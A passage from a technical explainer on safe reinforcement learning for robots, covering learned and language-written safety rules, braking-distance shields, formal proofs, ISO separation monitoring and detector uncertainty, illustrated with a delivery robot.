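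It is unclear which part of RDQ produces the benefit. No comparison agent had learned rules without a teacher, and none had hand-written rules, so the benefit could come mainly from the shield. The researchers list it as a limitation that the agent discards its rules when it detects a change. Shuffling the holes in FrozenLake leaves all four rules valid, but an agent that deleted the rules would have to fall through the ice again to relearn them. The researchers suggest updating only the rules that no longer hold.

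### Rules from an expert's labels

An expert can point out danger before anyone gets hurt. Rens, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains*, start from states that an expert has labelled safe or dangerous. Their program looks for a formula that is true in all the safe states and in none of the dangerous ones. The formula can also refer to chance and to the next few steps. Their test case was a chemical warehouse with stacks of containers, where rubidium explodes if it touches water:

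P≥0.9 F≤3 [on(x, y), on(y, z), rubidium(x), separator(y), water(z)]

A state satisfies this formula if some way of acting has at least a 0.9 probability of producing, within three steps, a stack with a separator between a rubidium container and the water container below it.

The program begins with a general formula and makes it more specific by adding relations, merging variables or naming particular objects. If a formula is false in one of the safe states, every more specific version is false there too, so the program abandons that branch. Rens and colleagues gave it four or eight safe examples and zero, four or eight dangerous ones. It found the formula above in every case, after checking an average of 253 to 386 candidates.

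The program failed when the correct rule contained an "or". In a second test, a state was safe if two rubidium containers were touching or two water containers were touching. The formula language has no "or", and given eight safe examples and at least four dangerous ones, the program found no formula that fitted. With four safe examples and no dangerous ones, one result required only that some object be on top of another. The robot's list of rules avoids this problem because each rule forbids something on its own, so the list works as an "or".

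The researchers call these experiments a proof of concept. They generated the examples at random and used the target formula to label them as safe or unsafe, so the labels had none of the mistakes a human expert might make. The program also needs a model that gives the probability of each action's effects.

### Rules in ordinary sentences

People who share a pavement with a robot could tell it what to avoid, even if they could not write the rule as a formula. For *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) hired online workers to write such instructions for the HazardWorld benchmark. They collected 984 for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Some limit how often the agent may enter an area, and others make an area off limits after a certain event. Relational constraints set a minimum distance, as in "Water will hurt you if you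 are two steps or less from them."

A neural network called the constraint interpreter reads the sentence and the agent's view, a square of 7 by 7 cells in the grid world. It marks the cells that the constraint concerns and estimates how many violations the sentence allows. Yang and colleagues trained it on the experiences of an agent that moved at random, and worked out the correct marks from that agent's violations. This method also learns from accidents, but the trained interpreter can handle new sentences without new accidents for each one. A second network uses the marks to choose actions. The researchers trained the interpreter first because, if they trained both together, the second network might learn from wrong marks.

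The researchers tested the agent with sentences it had not seen and with new rewards. In the grid world, for example, a key that had earned 3 points now took away 3. The agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as the comparison agents and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. They still consider the benchmark far from solved.

HazardWorld's constraints are weaker than a shield's rules because training keeps the expected number of violations below a limit, but nothing stops the agent from entering a marked cell. A shield could use the same marks to block such moves, but any error in the marks would become an error in the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) replaces the specially trained interpreter with general language models and does not use the true violation labels. Its system sometimes misclassified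 safe but risky actions as violations, which made the agent more cautious.

### Rules that people can edit

Requirements can change after training, for instance when a city closes a square to robots on market days. In *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026) propose keeping the rules in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as named relations between things. The graph holds hard constraints, preferences such as avoiding noise at night, and the conditions under which an action is applicable. If someone adds a hard constraint, the shield applies it at the next step without retraining. A new preference changes the reward, so the agent may need some further training.

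Their shield scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion. In the table above, "right", "down" and "stay" would get 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which keeps the network's two-to-one preference for "right" over each alternative. RDQ's equal shares reduce that preference to four to three.

Khandelwal and colleagues report no experiments. They see a central risk in *grounding*, the link between a symbol and what the agent can observe. If the robot cannot tell where the market square begins, a correct new rule about it may have no effect or the wrong one. They also think ordinary language is too ambiguous for the stored rules, but they would let people use it to request changes, which a program would then have to translate.

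### Rules written by language models

Language models can do this translation, but most work on language-guided robots uses them for other purposes. *From Words to Safety* (2025) notes that such systems usually treat safety as one goal to weigh against others, and only a few derive explicit constraints from language.

In *Don't Do That!*, Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn each instruction about what to avoid into a short Python function that returns whether a point in space is forbidden. An ordinary path-finding program then plans a route around the forbidden points. In a simulated house, a robot had to avoid a security camera's field of view, a hidden hole, a kitchen with an animal in it and the heat of a fireplace. The planner obeyed the constraint in all four scenarios and correctly reported that two of them had no permitted route.

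For the fireplace, the prompt gave the coordinates, the heat limit and the shape of the heat zone, so the model mainly had to turn a specification into code. Seffo and colleagues also assumed that nothing in the house moved, which makes the task much easier than steering around pedestrians.

Models make errors much more often when they translate ordinary language into formal logic. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) collects results for linear temporal logic and for PDDL, a language for describing actions and their effects to planning programs. *LTLGuard* (2026) tests smaller models, including a 12-billion-parameter model, with and without grammar checks and retrieved examples.

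| Source | Translation | Well-formed | Correct in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Safe LLM Agents* | temporal logic | above 90% | 44.4% to 86.11% |
| *Toward Safe LLM Agents* | PDDL | 96.1% | 24.8% to 34.2% |
| *LTLGuard* | temporal logic, 12B model alone | 51.4% | 31.4% |
| *LTLGuard* | temporal logic, same model with its best aids | 92.8% | 67.1% |

Even with the best aids, the 12-billion-parameter model got about a third of its formulas wrong. A shield would reject a badly formed rule at once, but it would enforce a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. For example, "do not cross until the light is green" can be translated as "not crossing, until green" or as "always, if crossing, then green". Both are valid formulas, but the first lets the robot cross on red after the light has been green once.

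Models can also make rules too strict. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) found that models tended to tighten limits and sometimes added constraints that had no basis in the description of where the system would operate. One model also introduced new variables. Tightening a limit could, for example, widen a delivery robot's minimum gap from one metre to three, which would seem safer but leave the robot stuck on a busy street.

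*AgentSpec* (2025) reports that its model-written rules missed some dangers and were too rigid when the requirement was vague. The rules intervened in 95.56 percent of risky cases, but the paper calls this figure precision, which normally means the share of interventions that were justified and so doesn't count missed dangers. In simulated driving, the rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios.

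### Checking a rule before using it

One remedy is to check a new formula against safety rules that people already trust. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) does this automatically and sends faulty formulas back for repair. No formula that passed the full check violated the trusted rules, and the final system was consistent with the user's intent more than 91 percent of the time. Someone still has to write the trusted rules, and a formula can comply with all of them and still not express what the user wanted.

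Another remedy is to test the rule on earlier runs. In *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes rules for agents that act in text-based simulations, such as a science laboratory and an online shop. The model fills in one of six rule templates, and a program replays earlier runs to check what the rule would have blocked. The rule passes if it would have blocked something in at least 30 percent of the failed runs and few useful actions overall.

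In the first attempt in the shop, Zhao and colleagues gave the model only failed runs, and its rule wrongly blocked 61.4 percent of the successful ones. The same problem would arise in the four-example case, where the two collisions alone would justify never moving up. Zhao and colleagues then gave the model both failed and successful runs. In the laboratory, rules that passed the replay test had a harmful blocking rate of 6.5 percent on new runs, compared with 23.1 percent for rules that failed it.

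With the final rules in force, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 70 percent to 0 in the laboratory and from 40 percent to 1 percent in the shop. Putting the same rules in the agent's instructions made almost no difference. The drop in violations is nearly automatic because the same program blocked and counted them. The rise in task scores, by 10.1 and 8.0 points, is better evidence that the rules were useful. In the main comparison, model-written rules scored higher than hand-written ones in the laboratory (62.1 to 55.3) and slightly lower in the shop (62.1 to 63.6).

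Replay can test a rule only on situations in the records. For example, replaying a delivery robot's past journeys could show that a new rule would stop it beside every shop window, but not that the rule overlooks wheelchairs if the robot had never encountered one.

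## What must the rule say when a robot cannot stop at once?

On a grid, "close" can mean one cell, because a robot stops as soon as it chooses to stay. A real robot keeps rolling while it brakes, and doubling its speed quadruples its braking distance. The delivery robot's original threshold of one metre would restrict it needlessly at low speed and stop it too late at high speed. "Close" must therefore depend on the robot's speed, its brakes and the action that the learner proposes.

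### The braking rule

Suppose the robot drives straight towards a lamp post at speed v. Its sensors measure a gap d, which may be wrong by up to e. Its brakes can slow it at a rate B, and the shield checks a new action at least once every T seconds. If the learner proposes an acceleration a, the shield has to assume that the robot will follow it for the whole interval T and only then brake:

1. During the interval, the robot travels vT + aT²/2, and its speed becomes v + aT.
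2. While it brakes to a standstill, it travels a further (v + aT)²/(2B).

The action is safe if these distances add up to less than d − e. Multiplying both sides by 2B and collecting terms gives the rule for allowing it:

2B(d − e) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) gives this test as the simplest example of its method, which it applies to learners that take camera images as input. The paper writes the gap as the robot's position minus the obstacle's, which would be negative for an obstacle ahead, so the subtraction must be reversed.

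For a robot moving at 1 m/s, with B = 2 m/s², T = 0.1 s and e = 0.1 m, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Proposed acceleration | Right-hand side | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| speed up at 1 m/s² | 1.63 | 0.51 m |
| hold speed | 1.40 | 0.45 m |
| brake at 2 m/s² | 1.00 | 0.35 m |

At a gap of 48 centimetres, the shield prevents the robot from speeding up but lets it hold its speed. A tenth of a second later the gap is 38 centimetres, and the robot has to brake hard. It stops after another 25 centimetres, when its measured distance from the post is 13 centimetres and its true distance is at least 3 centimetres.

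At 0.5 m/s, the same robot could hold its speed down to a gap of 0.21 metres, while at 2 m/s it would need 1.3 metres. In the notation of the earlier rules:

gap(robot, o) ≤ D(v, a) and action(a) → forbidden

D(v, a) is the required gap in the inequality. The first part is still a relation that is true or false for each object o, but whether it is true can now depend on the proposed action.

Every action that passes the test leaves the robot enough room to brake fully at the next check. The shield therefore needs to examine only one interval at a time, without storing a whole backup trajectory.

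The formula needs a correction when v + aT is negative, because the robot would then stop before the interval ends. The uncorrected formula models the robot as rolling backwards for the rest of the interval, and so underestimates how far it went forwards. The correct distance is v²/(2|a|). With T = 0.1 s and B = 2 m/s² the error is at most 2.5 millimetres, but it grows with the interval. For example, a robot that moves at 0.2 m/s and slows at 0.5 m/s² travels 4 centimetres before it stops, but with an interval of one second the uncorrected formula gives a negative distance.

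### A person who walks towards the robot

A lamp post stays where it is while the robot brakes, but a pedestrian may keep walking. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, assume only that no obstacle moves faster than some known speed V. Obstacles may turn, stop or head straight for the robot at any moment. If A is the robot's greatest acceleration, the robot may speed up or choose a new curve only if

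d > v²/(2B) + V·v/B + (A/B + 1)(A·T²/2 + T(v + V))

The first term is the robot's own braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. The last term covers the reaction interval, including the extra braking needed for any added speed. When V = 0, the rule reduces to the braking rule without the position error.

If a robot moves at 1 m/s and a pedestrian at 1.5 m/s, the first term is the 0.25 metres the robot travels while braking, since it takes half a second to stop and averages 0.5 m/s. The second term is the 0.75 metres the pedestrian covers in that time at full speed. With A = 1 m/s², the reaction term adds another 0.38 metres.

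Using the largest acceleration in every check would force a robot that can't speed up safely to brake hard, even if it could safely hold its speed. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove a version that uses the acceleration the robot has actually chosen. Another version adds the position error to the required distance, and a third gives each obstacle its own speed limit. Together they produce these thresholds for the delivery robot:

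| Proposed acceleration | Lamp post, V = 0 | Pedestrian, V = 1.5 m/s | Cyclist, V = 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed up at 1 m/s² | 0.51 m | 1.48 m | 3.76 m |
| hold speed | 0.45 m | 1.35 m | 3.45 m |
| brake at 2 m/s² | 0.35 m | 1.10 m | 2.85 m |

The rule now depends on what kind of object o is. If the robot mistakes a cyclist for a lamp post, it will come three metres too close before it slows down. A robot that can't tell kinds of objects apart has to treat every object as the fastest kind it might meet.

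Poor grip has a similar effect. Mitsch and colleagues model it by multiplying the braking power by the smallest fraction that might remain. If wet leaves halve the braking power, the gap the robot needs to hold its speed near a pedestrian grows from 1.35 to 2.35 metres.

These distances apply in every direction, so the rule no longer contains "ahead". The rule is therefore safe however the robot steers, but it can be very cautious. Mitsch and colleagues give the example of a robot driving at 4 m/s in a circle so small that it never gets more than 0.64 metres from its starting point. With a reaction time of one second, the basic rule requires four metres just to cover the distance travelled in that second. They prove that an alternative test, based on the obstacle's distance from the circle, is also safe, and the robot may make a move if either test permits it.

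Moving obstacles cost the robot a lot of speed in tight spaces. For a robot with A = B = 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, Mitsch and colleagues calculate these top speeds:

| Distance to the nearest obstacle | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move at up to 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m, as in a corridor | 1.48 m/s | 0.77 m/s |
| 0.25 m, as in a doorway | 0.61 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

The rule treats the door frame as something that might move at 1 m/s unless the robot can recognise it as fixed. In another configuration, which assumes obstacles might move at 2 m/s, the robot's top speed in the doorway is zero, so it is safe but never gets through.

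### Four guarantees and who is responsible

No rule can stop a cyclist from riding into a parked robot. A guarantee for a world with other movers therefore has to state which collisions the robot must prevent, and Mitsch and colleagues prove four versions:

| Guarantee | What the robot ensures | What it assumes about others | Who is responsible for any other collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | it never touches an obstacle | nothing else moves | nobody else, since only the robot moves |
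| Passive safety | it is at rest whenever a collision happens | nobody moves faster than V | whoever runs into the stationary robot |
| Passive friendly safety | it also stops far enough away for others to stop | others also have a known reaction time and braking power | whoever had room to stop and did not |
| Passive orientation safety | it is at rest in any collision with something it could see, and it can stop within the area it saw | nobody moves faster than V, and those out of view keep clear | whoever comes from outside its view |

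Passive safety needs few assumptions, and if every mover follows it, there are no collisions. But it also allows a robot to stop across a cycle lane when an approaching cyclist cannot stop in time, which Mitsch and colleagues call going "kamikaze".

Passive friendly safety rules it out by adding the obstacle's own stopping distance to the required gap:

V²/(2b_o) + τV

Here b_o is the minimum deceleration that can be relied on from the obstacle when it brakes, and τ is its longest reaction time. If a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s reacts within half a second and then slows at 3 m/s², their stopping distance adds 1.13 metres, so the delivery robot would need about 2.5 metres of clearance to hold its speed. The guarantee covers people who come round a corner without looking, provided they try to stop once they see the robot, but it does not cover someone who is looking at a phone.

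Passive orientation safety is for robots that can't see in every direction. Under ordinary passive safety, a person close behind the robot would force it to stop, even if it could drive away from them. Under the orientation version, the robot checks its distance only to obstacles it can see. But it must also be able to stop before it leaves the area it saw when it chose its curve. On a curve of radius r, with a field of view of angle γ (in radians), that area contains an arc of length γ·r.

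For example, a robot with a 90-degree view has 39 centimetres of visible path on a curve with a radius of 25 centimetres. At 1 m/s, the delivery robot would need 41 centimetres to speed up for one interval and then stop, so the rule blocks it from speeding up into that curve.

Mitsch and colleagues recommend this guarantee for structured spaces such as roads with lanes, where others can easily tell where a robot is going and what it can see. It is poorly suited to a pavement, where a child running up from behind does not know how wide the robot's field of view is, yet would be responsible for the collision under the definition.

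### What the proof covers

Mitsch and colleagues proved these guarantees in *differential dynamic logic*, a language for statements about programs that control physical motion. The statements have this form:

start → [(control; motion)*] safe

The star means that control and motion can repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So the whole formula means that if the robot starts in a suitable state, such as standing still, "safe" holds however long it drives and whatever choices it and the obstacles make.

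The control part lists the actions the robot may take. It may brake at any time, stay where it is if it has stopped, or choose a new curve and acceleration if the distance test permits. The motion part uses differential equations to describe how position and speed change continuously for up to T seconds. The proof therefore covers every instant between two checks, and all values of v, V, B, A and T that fit the stated conditions.

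The central step in Mitsch and colleagues' proof of passive safety is to show by induction that the gap always exceeds v²/(2B) + V·v/B while the robot is moving. That distance is just enough for full braking. The condition holds at the start because the robot is at rest, and if it holds before any permitted choice, it still holds after the motion that follows. They had to supply such conditions by hand, but the theorem prover KeYmaera completed 85 percent of the proof steps automatically.

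This kind of proof suits reinforcement learning because it doesn't depend on how the robot chooses among the permitted actions. A half-trained neural network or a random number generator can make the choice. As long as the shield allows only actions that pass the test, the guarantee holds from the first step of training.

The proof holds for the model, which may not match the real robot and its surroundings. The theorem does not apply if the brakes are weaker than B, a check comes later than T, or a runner moves faster than V. It also assumes that the robot has detected the obstacle.

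Mitsch and colleagues address part of this problem with ModelPlex, a method that turns a verified model into a program that monitors the real robot. The program compares successive measurements and checks whether the model allows the change between them. If not, it triggers a fallback such as an emergency stop. The program can detect a wrong assumption only after it affects the measurements. By the time they show that a cyclist is faster than V, the robot may no longer have enough room to stop.

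### When actions vary continuously

The grid robot had five actions, and its shield could test each of them. Real motors accept any speed or acceleration within their limits, so the shield must calculate a permitted range. This calculation is simple for the braking rule. At 1 m/s and 0.48 metres from the lamp post, the delivery robot may choose any acceleration from −2 to about 0.53 m/s². If the learner proposes 1 m/s², the shield can reduce it to 0.53 instead of choosing a permitted action at random.

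A robot arm is harder because several joints move at once and each part of the arm must avoid every obstacle. ATACOM, short for "Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold", deals with this by changing what the learner's outputs mean. AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by the method's developers, compares it to moving on a sphere. A point whose velocity is always tangent to the sphere stays on its surface, so a learner that can choose only tangent directions cannot move the point off it.

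A minimum distance from a person doesn't define a surface, since the robot may be anywhere beyond it. ATACOM therefore adds a *slack variable* μ, which measures how much room is left:

minimum distance − actual distance + μ = 0

The combinations of position and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface called the "constraint manifold". The designer also limits how fast the slack can shrink. If it can shrink by at most its current value per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s with one metre to spare, but only 0.1 m/s with ten centimetres. The robot can still move sideways or away as fast as before.

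Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, extended the method to people and other objects that the robot does not control. In slightly simplified notation, their calculation is:

(command, change in slack) = N·u − J⁺·F − K·J⁺·c

The learner supplies u, and the matrix N turns it into a motion along the surface. F is the change in the constraint that comes from elsewhere, such as a person walking towards the robot, and the second term cancels it. The last term corrects any accumulated error c, and K sets the strength of the correction. J⁺ converts both terms into motor commands. The learner has no forbidden actions to avoid, so any standard model-free algorithm can train it.

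The correction is necessary because a digital controller moves in small, straight steps. A step along a tangent ends slightly off a curved surface, and these errors add up. According to the AIhub article, some violation will remain, but faster control can make it as small as the designer likes.

### Tests with a cup of water

A single point and distance don't describe a person reaching across a table well, so Liu and colleagues use a *signed distance function*, which gives the distance from any point in space to the surface of a body and is negative inside it. A neural network estimates this function for a human body in any posture. The program evaluates it at chosen points along the robot's arm and requires a minimum distance at each one. In the simulated table and shelf tasks, nine such points, joint limits, and other conditions gave 34 constraints in total.

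The robot was a TIAGo++, which has two arms on a wheeled base. In one simulated task, it had to deliver a cup of water without spilling it while a person moved around the same table. The person's movements came from about 18,000 recorded data points. Over two million training steps, the robot collided 9.2 times on average, or about once every 217,000 steps. This rate is very low for an agent that is still exploring, but a hard constraint would allow no collisions.

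In another simulated task, the robot had to cross a room while a second robot drove around without reacting to it. The robot had far fewer collisions with ATACOM than with SafeLayer, which corrects an action only when it would violate a constraint. Liu and colleagues explain that SafeLayer needs a larger safety margin around moving obstacles, which limits how well it does the task. A simple hand-written controller combined with ATACOM did even better than the learned policy, so for driving to a fixed target, the constraints provided the safety and learning added little.

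Liu and colleagues then moved policies trained in simulation to the real robot, with ATACOM still active. The robot reached for objects on a shelf in 25 trials and carried a cup, filled with sugar instead of water, near a person in another 25. It had no collisions in either test. In the cup test, it completed 96 percent of the trials without a spill and kept a minimum distance of about 18 centimetres from the person.

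They report 100 percent safety, which 25 trials can't establish. A robot with a 10 percent chance of colliding in each trial would still complete 25 without a collision about 7 percent of the time. A motion-capture system also made the task easier by tracking the person's exact posture, but the researchers had told the person to ignore the robot, which made it harder than with someone who steps aside.

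### Constraints that leave out momentum

In Liu and colleagues' arm tasks, the learner controlled the joints' speeds directly, so a minimum distance was a reasonable constraint. If the learner controls acceleration instead, the robot can be at a permitted distance but moving too fast to stop in time.

Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show the effect in simulated air hockey, where the learner controls the acceleration of a robot arm. They ran ATACOM with two hand-written constraints, only one of which was *forward invariant*, meaning that a robot that satisfies it now can keep satisfying it. The braking rule has this property, unlike a fixed minimum distance. With the other constraint, ATACOM violated the limits about as much as a learner with no safety method.

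Forward-invariant constraints can be difficult to write, so Günster and colleagues developed D-ATACOM, which learns one from experience. A neural network estimates the total future violations from each state, giving later ones less weight, and the uncertainty of that estimate. The constraint limits the average over the worst outcomes, so a state with a small chance of a serious violation can count as unsafe even if its expected total is low. The program keeps unsafe experiences in a separate memory so that the network doesn't forget them as the robot improves, a problem Saunders and colleagues had with their Pong agent.

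In a simulated room, a TIAGo++ had to avoid another robot that was waving its arm, and it could see the position of that robot's hand but not of its joints. D-ATACOM had fewer violations and better final performance than every method it was compared with, and it was the only one that learned to dodge actively. In air hockey it was safer than the other learned methods but improved more slowly. Its main drawback is that the robot has to enter unsafe states to learn which ones are unsafe, which Günster and colleagues say makes training on real robots difficult. The braking rule doesn't require such experience because it is based on physics.

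### The separation distance in factories

Engineers in industry arrived at almost the same formula. The current standard for installing industrial robots, ISO 10218-2 in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work near people. Both documents include *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot keeps a protective distance that changes as it and the people around it move. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross describe using external observer systems in the robot's work area to do this.

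Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give the specification's formula:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person covers, S_r is the distance the robot covers before it reacts, and S_s is its stopping distance. C is how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect them. Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

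*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* rewrites the first three terms using speeds and times. For a robot that brakes steadily from speed v, the part for the stopping time t is (v/2 + V)·t. Since t = v/B, this equals v²/(2B) + V·v/B, the same two terms that Mitsch and colleagues use. The purpose is also close to passive safety, since the formula is meant to ensure that the robot stops before an approaching person can touch it, according to *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing*.

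If the system can't measure a person's speed, ISO/TS 15066 assumes 1.6 m/s at distances above half a metre and 2 m/s below that. At 1.6 m/s, the delivery robot would need to be 1.41 metres plus the allowance C from the person to keep its speed. Each additional tenth of a second of reaction time would add 26 centimetres, so a slower program for detecting people increases the required distance even if it is more accurate.

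Bricher and Müller measured this delay for several neural networks, from the camera image to the moment when a robot arm had slowed down. In their feasibility study, the system allows contact if the robot is moving slowly enough to stay within the force and pressure limits for each part of the body. The robot slows to that speed when someone comes near but does not have to stop, so they leave S_s out of the formula. The system shortened the work cycle by up to 15 percent compared with conventional safety equipment.

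The ISO standard does not cover the delivery robot. It excludes service robots that the public can approach and the driving of robots on mobile platforms, and it assumes that the people nearby are working adults. Its distances could serve as a starting point, but the walking speed it assumes is too low for a pavement with bicycles. If the delivery robot held its speed at a gap of 1.41 metres and then braked, a cyclist approaching at 5 m/s would hit it while it was still moving at about 0.7 m/s.

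## What if the robot is unsure what it sees?

A distance rule protects a pedestrian only if the robot knows that the pedestrian is there. A detector can let the shield down in three ways:

- It misses an object. The shield's list then has no entry for it, no rule can match, and the robot drives on as if the pavement were empty.
- It misplaces an object, for example by reporting a pedestrian at 60 centimetres who is really at 45.
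- It meets a kind of object that the rules do not name. If the rules set distances for pedestrians, cyclists and lamp posts, a dog on a long lead has no distance of its own.

A rule about any object x would cover the dog, but only if the detector reports objects it cannot classify. Errors in an object's position are the easiest to deal with, because the robot can keep a larger distance from everything.

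### A detector trained on pasted pictures

Hunt and colleagues, whose braking rule already subtracts a position error from the measured gap, built a system called *verifiably safe reinforcement learning* (VSRL) on this idea. The learner receives an image and may use anything in it to earn reward. A separate detector extracts from the same image only the positions of objects that matter for safety. Nikonova and colleagues read these positions from game memory instead.

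To avoid labelling thousands of images by hand, Hunt and colleagues took one picture of each safety-relevant object and one of the background. A program rotated and mirrored the objects and pasted them onto the background at random positions to produce as many labelled training images as needed. From these images, a small neural network learned to estimate, for each point on a coarse grid, the probability that an object of a given kind is centred there. The detector reports an object where this probability peaks and is at least 0.5, so it omits an object that reaches only 0.49.

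Each step of training then runs as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action on the basis of the image.
2. The detector turns the image into a list of objects and positions.
3. A monitor checks the action against a model of motion that the researchers have verified with a theorem prover, in the same logic that Mitsch and colleagues used.
4. If the action passes, the agent carries it out. If it fails, the shield picks one of the safe actions at random, each with equal probability.

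Hunt and colleagues prove that every state the agent reaches is safe, from the first step of training, under four assumptions:

- The detector gives the position of every safety-relevant object to within a known distance ε, and the designer knows the largest number of objects that can appear.
- The agent starts in a safe state, and every state that it can reach through safe actions offers at least one more safe action.
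- The model of the surroundings allows for every change that can really happen.
- The model of the agent's own behaviour allows for everything its actions can really do.

They consider these assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems", but the first is not mild on a pavement. It limits how far the detector may misplace an object, and because it applies to every object, it also assumes the detector never misses one. A missed pedestrian has no estimated position, so no value of ε can account for the error.

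Some of the same researchers are more cautious in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020). They describe a similar system that finds objects by matching them to stored templates, and acknowledge that it does nothing to ensure that the vision is robust. They propose testing vision systems against facts about the world, such as object permanence. For example, a pedestrian who was a metre ahead a tenth of a second ago must still be nearby. Such a test would catch a detector that briefly loses the pedestrian, but not one that never detected the pedestrian.

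Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a shield. In the first environment below, the agent collects crosses and avoids circles. In the second, a car follows another without hitting it or falling too far behind. In the third, the agent must reach a goal without touching any obstacle. The figures are medians over at least four training runs.

| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
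|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses and circles | 7500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal finding | 3733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |

VSRL also took no unsafe actions in a fourth environment, where hitting obstacles could earn extra reward. The shield reduced reward very little in two of the three environments in the table, and in cruise control the shielded agent earned far more. But these environments contain simple drawn objects of constant size, so the detector had a much easier task than it would on a street. The lack of unsafe actions is good evidence that the shield works when the detector does, but little evidence of what happens when the detector fails.

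### How wide must the margin be?

VSRL needs a value for ε, and somebody has to find it. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, measured it with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a detector's past errors into a margin for new cases. Their detector draws a box around each object it finds, and the robot must stay out of the boxes. The margin comes from practice rooms in which the true positions are known:

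1. In each room, run the detector from many viewpoints.
2. Find the smallest margin by which the boxes must grow, on every side, to cover all the visible objects from all those viewpoints.
3. Sort the rooms by this margin and choose a value that is large enough for the desired share of them.

With 400 rooms and a target of 85 percent, the standard method takes the 341st smallest margin. Dixit and colleagues use a slightly higher target to be 99 percent confident that an unlucky choice of practice rooms has not misled them.

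Step 2 uses the worst viewpoint in each room, which gave a margin of 73 centimetres. When the researchers averaged the errors over viewpoints instead, the margin was 2 centimetres. The average is misleading because what the robot detects affects where it goes, which in turn affects what it detects next. A robot that overlooks a chair leg may steer towards it and end up at an angle from which the detector does even worse.

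The researchers tested both margins on a four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, which had to cross a room with four to eight chairs in 30 different arrangements. With the 2-centimetre margin, the robot mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. With the 73-centimetre margin, its paths were about as long, and it was safe in 27 of the 30 trials. That 90 percent rate is above the target of 85 percent, but with so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 98 percent.

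With a margin of 73 centimetres instead of 10, the delivery robot would need a gap of 1.08 metres rather than 0.45 to keep its speed near a lamp post, and it could not pass through many doorways. Dixit and colleagues avoid much of this problem by combining views. If the enlarged box from every view covers the chair, the chair must lie where the boxes overlap, so the robot can treat the rest as free. The forbidden area shrinks quickly as the robot looks around. This works only for objects that stand still, the only case they tested, because a pedestrian can walk out of the overlap between one view and the next.

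Unlike ε in VSRL, this margin accounts for some missed objects. If the detector overlooks one chair in a practice room, the boxes around the other chairs have to grow until they cover it too, so the room counts as one that needs a large margin. However, the guarantee holds only for new rooms of the same sort as the practice rooms, and it allows a failure in up to 15 percent of them, which makes it much weaker than a hard constraint.

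### Weighing each action by its risk

A margin treats a doubtful detection and a certain one alike. Yet the detector usually knows more than it reports, since it computes a probability for each object before it says yes or no. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, who are a different group from the one behind HazardWorld, pass these probabilities on to the shield. Their rules can have probabilities too. A program works out P(safe | s, a), the chance that action a is safe in state s, and the shield multiplies the learner's probability for each action by it:

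π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

Here π is the learner's policy and π⁺ is the shielded one. The denominator is the chance that the learner's policy picks a safe action, which is the sum of π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) over all actions. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Shielding makes actions that are safer than average more likely and riskier ones less likely.

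In Yang and colleagues' example, a car's sensors report an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, on the left with probability 0.2 and on the right with probability 0.5. If there is an obstacle in front and the car accelerates, it crashes with probability 0.9. Accelerating therefore causes a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and is safe with probability 0.28. In Yang's AIhub article, *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), turning towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.4, so a left turn is safe with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92 and a right turn with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

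| Action | Learner's probability | Chance of being safe | Shielded probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The learner's policy is safe with probability 0.592, so the probability of accelerating drops from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.592 = 0.24, which matches the article. Without the steering rules, it would be 0.22.

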